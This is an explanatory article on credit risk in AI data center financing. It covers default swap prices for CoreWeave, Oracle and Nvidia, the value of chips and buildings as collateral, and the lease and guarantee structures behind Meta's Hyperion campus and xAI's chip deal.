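By 6 November the yield on those bonds had passed 16%. Owen (2026), in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*, summarizes a CNBC report that linked the rise to new political obstacles to data centers. On 25 November, CoreWeave's swaps jumped a record 209 basis points to 1,534 during the day.

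These prices can fall quickly too. The Next Web's *CoreWeave’s borrowing costs just fell from 10% to 7%* reported that CoreWeave's swap price was 49% below its December 2025 peak. Applied Digital, which was building a data center for CoreWeave, had just sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds at a yield of 7%, down from the 10% investors had demanded for the same project six months earlier. The December swap price looked like a poor forecast by the summer, but a much better one by November.

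At the latest prices available, the companies compare as follows:

| Company | Five-year insurance, in basis points | Implied risk of default | Bond yield | S&P rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 1,534 at the day's high, 25 November | 72% | About 15%, late November | Junk |
| Oracle | 385, 4 December | 27% | 8.47%, 4 December | BBB- |
| SpaceX | 296, 25 November | 22% | 7.3% on 30-year bonds, early August | Investment grade |
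| Nvidia | 143, 24 November | 11% | Not reported | AA, under review for a cut |

The SpaceX yield is less certain than the others because it comes from a blog post, *Hyperscaler bond yields climb while Nvidia default insurance hits record* (Mark, 2026).

The price of insuring Nvidia's debt against default is remarkably high for a company with an AA rating, and about the same as Oracle's a year earlier. Some of it reflects doubts about how Nvidia is run. Its swaps stayed expensive even after Jensen Huang returned as chief executive in November. Two days later, S&P said it might lower Nvidia's rating by one step within 90 days, because his departure and return had exposed weaknesses in the board's independence and succession planning.

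### Whether the stress has spread

The price of default insurance has risen for stronger borrowers as well as the weakest. Reuters reported that insurance on Alphabet, Amazon and Meta also reached record prices in October, though it cost far less than Oracle's. The price for Alphabet set new records on 24 and 25 November. But a record means less for companies whose insurance hardly traded before late 2025, because there is barely a year of earlier prices to compare it with.

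Reuters does not mention a record for Microsoft, the only one of the four largest hyperscalers that still had positive free cash flow in the latest results. Axios found in July that default insurance was cheapest for Apple among the technology giants, and Apple had spent much less on AI. So investors seem to distinguish companies that need outside money from those that don't. Also in July, analysts at the rating agency Moody's wrote that credit measures were "still very strong for most of these companies".

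The price of default insurance has risen much less for companies outside AI. On 25 November, the index of swaps on investment-grade companies reached its highest level since 31 March, which returned it to roughly where it had been then. Oracle's price has almost doubled since the end of March, when it was about 198 basis points. This is good evidence that the stress is concentrated in AI.

Bond yields show a similar pattern, though they are harder to interpret because government bond yields have also risen. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026) put the average yield on junk bonds at 8.41% in mid-October, its highest in 18 months. Oracle was paying slightly more than that in December despite its investment-grade rating, and CoreWeave nearly twice as much.

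In 2008, Oracle was profitable and had modest debts, but the price of insuring its debt against default still rose to almost 200 basis points because investors were afraid to lend to nearly anyone. The investment-grade index rose above 250 that year. Oracle went on to repay its lenders. By the end of November 2026, insuring its debt cost almost twice as much as it had in 2008, without any comparable panic in the wider market. The new record therefore reflects much more worry about Oracle itself than the old one did.

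Swap prices for banks in 2008 show the risk of relying on them. In early 2007, insuring the debt of a large Wall Street bank cost well under 1% a year, so the market gave almost no warning of the crisis. Lehman's price was only about 700 basis points on its last trading day before bankruptcy. Morgan Stanley's passed 1,000 in October 2008, but the bank survived with help from the government and a Japanese investor. Oracle's price is a little over half of Lehman's last one, and CoreWeave's is more than twice as high. Those banks, however, depended on lenders who could withdraw their money overnight, and their failure threatened everyone who traded with them. Expensive insurance on CoreWeave is bad news for its lenders, but it also means they have had time to prepare, which is why Furman thinks nervous lenders are safer.

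Oracle is the company most likely to spread the stress, because so many cautious investors own its debt. According to 赵, it had about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of American investment-grade debt in July, more than any other company outside finance. If Oracle lost its investment-grade rating, those bonds would leave the index, and funds that track it would have to sell them. The buyers would mostly be junk-bond investors, and the bonds would equal about 8% of the roughly $1.5 trillion American junk-bond market. To buy them, these investors would probably sell other companies' bonds, which would raise borrowing costs even for companies that don't build data centers. The index uses the middle of the ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch, so a cut by S&P alone would not remove Oracle's bonds. Two of the three agencies would have to rate Oracle as junk.

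## What lenders could recover from a data center

Authers likens the role of data centers in the AI boom to that of houses in 2008. Investors had already questioned data centers as collateral, and in January Aldasoro and colleagues noted doubts about whether those behind some large deals would hold their value. A data center combines two very different assets: a building with a power supply, and the chips inside it.

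| | House | Data center building and power supply | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful life | Many decades | 20 years or more | Five or six years in most company accounts |
| Other uses | Almost any family can live in it | Other kinds of computing, but little else | Other AI or scientific work |
| Possible buyers | Millions of households | At most a few dozen large companies and funds | Many companies, which can buy a few at a time |
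| Who normally repays the loan | One household among thousands | Often a single tenant | One or a few customers |

The chips cost far more than the building. Aldasoro and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the physical structure accounts for a quarter of the cost of a new data center and the computing equipment for the rest. A campus that Meta is building in El Paso, Texas, roughly fits. Meta (2026) puts the cost of its buildings, power, cooling and network connections at about $14 billion for one gigawatt of capacity. The investment blogger findvalue23 estimates in *Study* that a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion with the chips included, so these long-lived parts would be 23% to 28% of the total.

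The site is the better part of the collateral. Much of its value in 2026 comes from the power connection, because a new site can wait years for one. The political obstacles that hurt CoreWeave's bonds in November also make finished sites harder to replace. But sites are scarce only while companies want more computing power. An empty data center in rural Louisiana would be worth less as a warehouse than it cost to build, and in an AI bust the few companies that could use it as a data center would probably have empty buildings of their own.

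Lenders look mainly at the tenant. World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?* mentions 27 deals in 2025 in which data center operators sold bonds to be repaid from tenants' rent. If a data center's only tenant leaves, the rent stops.

### How long chips keep earning

Companies spread the cost of a server over five or six years in their accounts, but the exact number is a judgment. At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened its estimate to 5.5 years, while Amazon cut its estimate from six years to five for some machines because AI technology was changing so fast. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) recorded $4.38 billion of depreciation on servers and network equipment that had cost about $102 billion, which implies a life of 5.8 years, close to its estimate.

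A server depreciated over 5.5 years loses 27% of its value in a year and a half. American house prices took several years to fall that much during the housing bust.

So far, many chips have earned money for longer than the accounts assume. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, and Akash Network (2026), a marketplace for computing power, still rented it out for an average of $1.49 an hour in early November 2026. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks the prices that 75 providers advertise for GPUs, the type of chip that runs most AI models:

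| When the chips came out | Median price per hour, October 2024 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 | +157% |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 | +19% |
| Before 2020 | $1.77 | $1.06 | −40% |

The first row overstates the increase because providers now list newer and more expensive chips than they did in 2024. The second row is more useful to lenders because it includes the A100 and the H100, the main chips used in the first years of the boom. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, and that some of the new contracts run until 2028, which is good for lenders who financed those chips in 2023.

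However, Akash Network attributes the price increases of early 2026 to a shortage, not to any increase in what the hardware is worth. In 2025, most of the market expected H100 rents to keep falling as newer chips arrived. The shortage prevented that, but rents could still fall if there is a glut. Digital Citizen lists several possible causes of a glut, including weaker demand, more chip production and too much data center construction.

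Old chips can also become uneconomic while they still work, because they use more power for the same computation. An A100 draws up to 400 watts and Nvidia's newer B200 about 1,000. In April, the investor Tunguz (2026) expected B200s to rent for more than $5 an hour over the summer. At $5, a B200 earns about $5 an hour per kilowatt, while an A100 rented at $1.49 earns about $3.70. An owner with a fixed power supply would earn about a third more from the new chips, but would first have to buy them. Tunguz also found that the gap between rents for the B200 and the older H200 had widened to $1.80 an hour, which he took as a sign of depreciation.

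The rental evidence therefore supports the five- or six-year chip lifespans assumed in company accounts, as long as demand stays strong. It is much weaker evidence of what chips would fetch if many lenders had to sell them at once. Fiber-optic cables still worked after the telecom bust, but that did little to support their price.

### A tenant that leaves after four years

Suppose a data center costs $10 billion: $2.5 billion for the land, building and power connection, and $7.5 billion for equipment. The tenant leaves after four years, and the lender has to sell everything it can claim. In a strong market, the building sells for 80% of its cost and the equipment for a third, its book value under six-year depreciation. In a weak market, the building sells for half its cost and the equipment for a tenth.

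Three possible loans, all at 8% interest and with equal yearly payments, would turn out as follows, in billions of dollars:

| Loan | Still owed after four years | Recovered in a strong market | Recovered in a weak market |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 billion against everything, over ten years | 5.5 | 4.5 (82%) | 2.0 (36%) |
| $8 billion against everything, over five years | 1.9 | 1.9 (100%) | 1.9 (100%) |
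| $2.25 billion against the building alone, over 20 years | 2.0 | 2.0 (99%) | 1.25 (62%) |

The first two loans have the same collateral, but the five-year lender gets its money back before the chips lose most of their value. In exchange, the borrower must pay $2.0 billion a year, compared with $1.2 billion for the ten-year loan, and so needs a tenant who can pay much more rent. The shift to long-term debt that Eren found is more worrying because long loans against chips are the dangerous ones.

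The weak market is also more likely. A tenant might leave in a strong market because it managed its business badly, but most would leave because they needed less computing power, and other companies would probably need less too. The ten-year lender's 36% recovery is close to the 40% that traders assume when they price default insurance. The example leaves out legal fees and the months without rent, so the real recovery would be somewhat lower.

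### How Meta finances Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how a strong tenant can persuade lenders to worry less about the building. Meta (2025) announced the deal with Blue Owl in October 2025, and findvalue23 adds details of the bonds and leases. It works in five steps:

1. Meta contributed land and a partly built campus to a joint venture. Funds managed by Blue Owl contributed about $7 billion in cash, and Meta took about $3 billion out, keeping 20% of the venture.
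2. A special purpose vehicle called Beignet sold $27.3 billion of bonds at 6.58% interest. The buyers included the bond manager PIMCO and, according to Fortune (2025), BlackRock, which took more than $3 billion.
3. The venture builds the campus for about $27 billion. Meta manages the construction and pays for overruns beyond 105% of the budget.
4. Meta rents the whole campus from June 2029. The first lease lasts four years, and Meta can extend it four times, to 20 years in total. Its rent pays the interest and gradually repays the bonds.
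5. Meta can leave at the end of any four-year period. If it does so in the first 16 years, it may have to make a payment under a *residual value guarantee*, a promise that the campus will still be worth a certain amount.

The $27 billion covers only buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. By the three-quarters rule, the chips would cost about another $80 billion. The bondholders have no claim on the chips, so their collateral is smaller but lasts much longer. The cost of the whole project is less certain. Stan (2026) reports in *Meta's Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town* that it has grown from $10 billion to more than $50 billion in under two years, although Meta still put the venture's part at $27 billion in its March accounts.

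The bonds stay off Meta's balance sheet because of an accounting judgment. Under American accounting rules, a company must include such a venture in its accounts if it controls the decisions that matter most to the venture's results and has a large enough stake in those results. Meta manages construction, will look after the buildings and will be their only tenant. But it concluded that the decisions that matter most are about finding new tenants and selling the buildings, and that it does not control those decisions. GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor, EY, singled out this treatment in the annual report. Auditors do this when a judgment is especially difficult, which doesn't mean they think it is wrong.

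*Financing the AI infrastructure boom* calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because they work much like debt. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Meta helped make them popular. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that "leverage does not disappear by being out of sight", so Meta's creditors should take it into account.

The arrangement also costs more than ordinary borrowing. Meta's own bonds due in 2053 yielded 5.44%, about 1.1 percentage points less than the Hyperion bonds, a difference of roughly $310 million a year at first. findvalue23 thinks Meta accepts this to protect its credit rating and borrow more cheaply later. On a July call with analysts, Meta (2026) gave a different reason, saying it had "a lot of open questions" about how much computing capacity it would need from 2028 and that these partnerships let it decide later. The option to leave therefore serves a business purpose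 as well as an accounting one.

According to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), Moody's counted $969 billion in data center rent that the five largest hyperscalers had promised by the end of 2025. Such totals can understate how much lenders have at stake. Hyperion's first leases, for example, commit Meta to only $12.3 billion of rent, less than half the value of the bonds.

### Who loses if Meta leaves Hyperion

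The rent is about $3.1 billion a year for the first four years. Blue Owl's 80% share is just under $2.5 billion a year, almost exactly enough to repay $27.3 billion at 6.58% in equal payments over 20 years. The actual repayment schedule may differ, but with equal payments Beignet would still owe about $24 billion in 2033, when Meta can first leave. The bondholders need close to 20 years of rent from Meta or another tenant.

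The loan would be reckless if lenders had only the building to rely on. The bonds are slightly larger than the estimated cost of the whole campus, but Blue Owl's 80% share of that cost is only $21.6 billion. Interest until the rent begins adds up to about $6.5 billion, and most of the difference between the bonds and Blue Owl's share probably goes toward paying it. According to a Bloomberg report quoted by invest24, a page of private investment notes, the vehicle had only about $2.5 billion of equity to absorb losses before the bondholders.

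Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that Meta's guarantee helped start a bidding war among lenders for the loan. If Meta leaves and certain other conditions apply, it has to pay the difference if the campus's market value is below a threshold, which starts at about $28 billion and falls over time.

Suppose the threshold has fallen to $25 billion by 2033, and the bondholders have first claim on what the venture receives. If the campus is worth $20 billion, Meta pays $5 billion. If it is worth $10 billion, Meta pays $15 billion. Either way the venture ends up with $25 billion, enough to repay the $24 billion of bonds. Blue Owl's investors may lose much of their equity, but Meta bears most of the fall in value.

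The guarantee also discourages Meta from leaving when the lenders would be in most danger. If the campus were worth $20 billion, Meta could pay $5 billion to leave and avoid about $12 billion in rent over another four years. If the campus were worth $10 billion, Meta would have to pay $15 billion to leave, more than it would save in rent, so it would probably do better to stay, even in a half-empty building.

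Meta puts its maximum possible loss at $45.99 billion, considerably more than the campus costs to build. That figure consists of its $2.37 billion investment, the $12.31 billion of rent, the $28 billion guarantee and, by subtraction, about $3.3 billion that it still has to contribute to construction. Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it does not think a payment is probable. Even a $15 billion payment would be less than half the cash Meta's operations generated in the second quarter of 2026.

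The bondholders still have some risk. Meta has not spelled out the other conditions in its accounts, and the guarantee covers only the first 16 years. Beignet would still owe about $8.5 billion at that point on the equal-payment schedule, and the bondholders would depend on Meta staying for the last four years or on the building's value. The guarantee also depends on Meta's ability to pay. S&P rates the bonds A+, one step below Meta itself, so investors are mostly lending to Meta with a building as extra security. Authers' comparison with a bank and a struggling homeowner doesn't fit this deal well.

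Meta used almost the same structure in El Paso, with BlackRock instead of Blue Owl, $12.5 billion of debt and a guarantee threshold of about $13 billion. In both deals, the threshold starts slightly above the debt. Even so, Prior (2026) reported in July, in *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ*, that Meta faced higher borrowing costs on the El Paso deal.

### When the tenant is an AI lab or a neocloud

Elon Musk's AI company xAI agreed to a deal in October 2025 that looks similar to Hyperion but gives lenders much weaker protection. According to findvalue23, a special purpose vehicle would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI for five years. The vehicle planned to raise about $12.5 billion in debt and $7.5 billion in equity, including up to about $2 billion from Nvidia. The lenders could seize the chips but had no claim on xAI's other assets.

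| | Hyperion | xAI's chips | CoreWeave's next chip loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main collateral | A building and its power supply | Chips | Chips and a customer contract |
| Who pays for the computing capacity | Meta | xAI | Meta |
| Debt as a share of the money raised or spent | About 92% | About 63% | More than 90% |
| Interest rate or yield | 6.58% | About 12.5% | 7% to 7.5% |

The lenders to xAI asked for almost twice the interest and a much larger cushion. If xAI stopped paying on the first day, the chips could lose more than a third of their value before the lenders lost anything. This cushion shrinks as the chips age unless xAI's rent repays the debt as quickly as the chips lose value.

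A CoreWeave loan that *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) described in late November had a yield about half that of the company's unsecured bonds, which shows how much lenders value a strong customer. The customer also matters in an earlier loan, which lets CoreWeave borrow 90% against one group of contracts, reportedly with Microsoft, but only 75% against another, reportedly with OpenAI.

A Meta contract with CoreWeave is worth less to a lender than a Meta lease at Hyperion. At Hyperion, Meta has to pay rent even if construction is late, although it gets credits that it recovers gradually. Cape Fear Advisors points out that CoreWeave's customers have to pay only if CoreWeave delivers the computing power. If CoreWeave went bankrupt and stopped running its data centers, the lenders could lose the customer's payments. They would then have to sell the chips or find another company to operate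 them.

A developer with weak credit can also struggle to borrow before its building is finished. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reported in September that CleanSpark, a lower-rated company building a data center for Meta, had to offer investors big concessions to get financing. Although Meta had signed the lease, investors still faced the risk that CleanSpark would not finish the building.

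Two data centers in Texas and Wisconsin fit Authers' comparison more closely. In October 2025, banks prepared $38 billion of loans for Vantage, which develops the buildings for Oracle to use in its partnership with OpenAI. Vantage pays only interest during construction, so it will still owe the full amount when the buildings open. If OpenAI then needs less computing power than it ordered, Oracle still has to pay the rent, though its credit rating is one step above junk and it has billions of dollars of other debt to repay. If Oracle can't pay, the lenders can seize the buildings, but they will need a new tenant just after one of the largest buyers of computing power has cut back.
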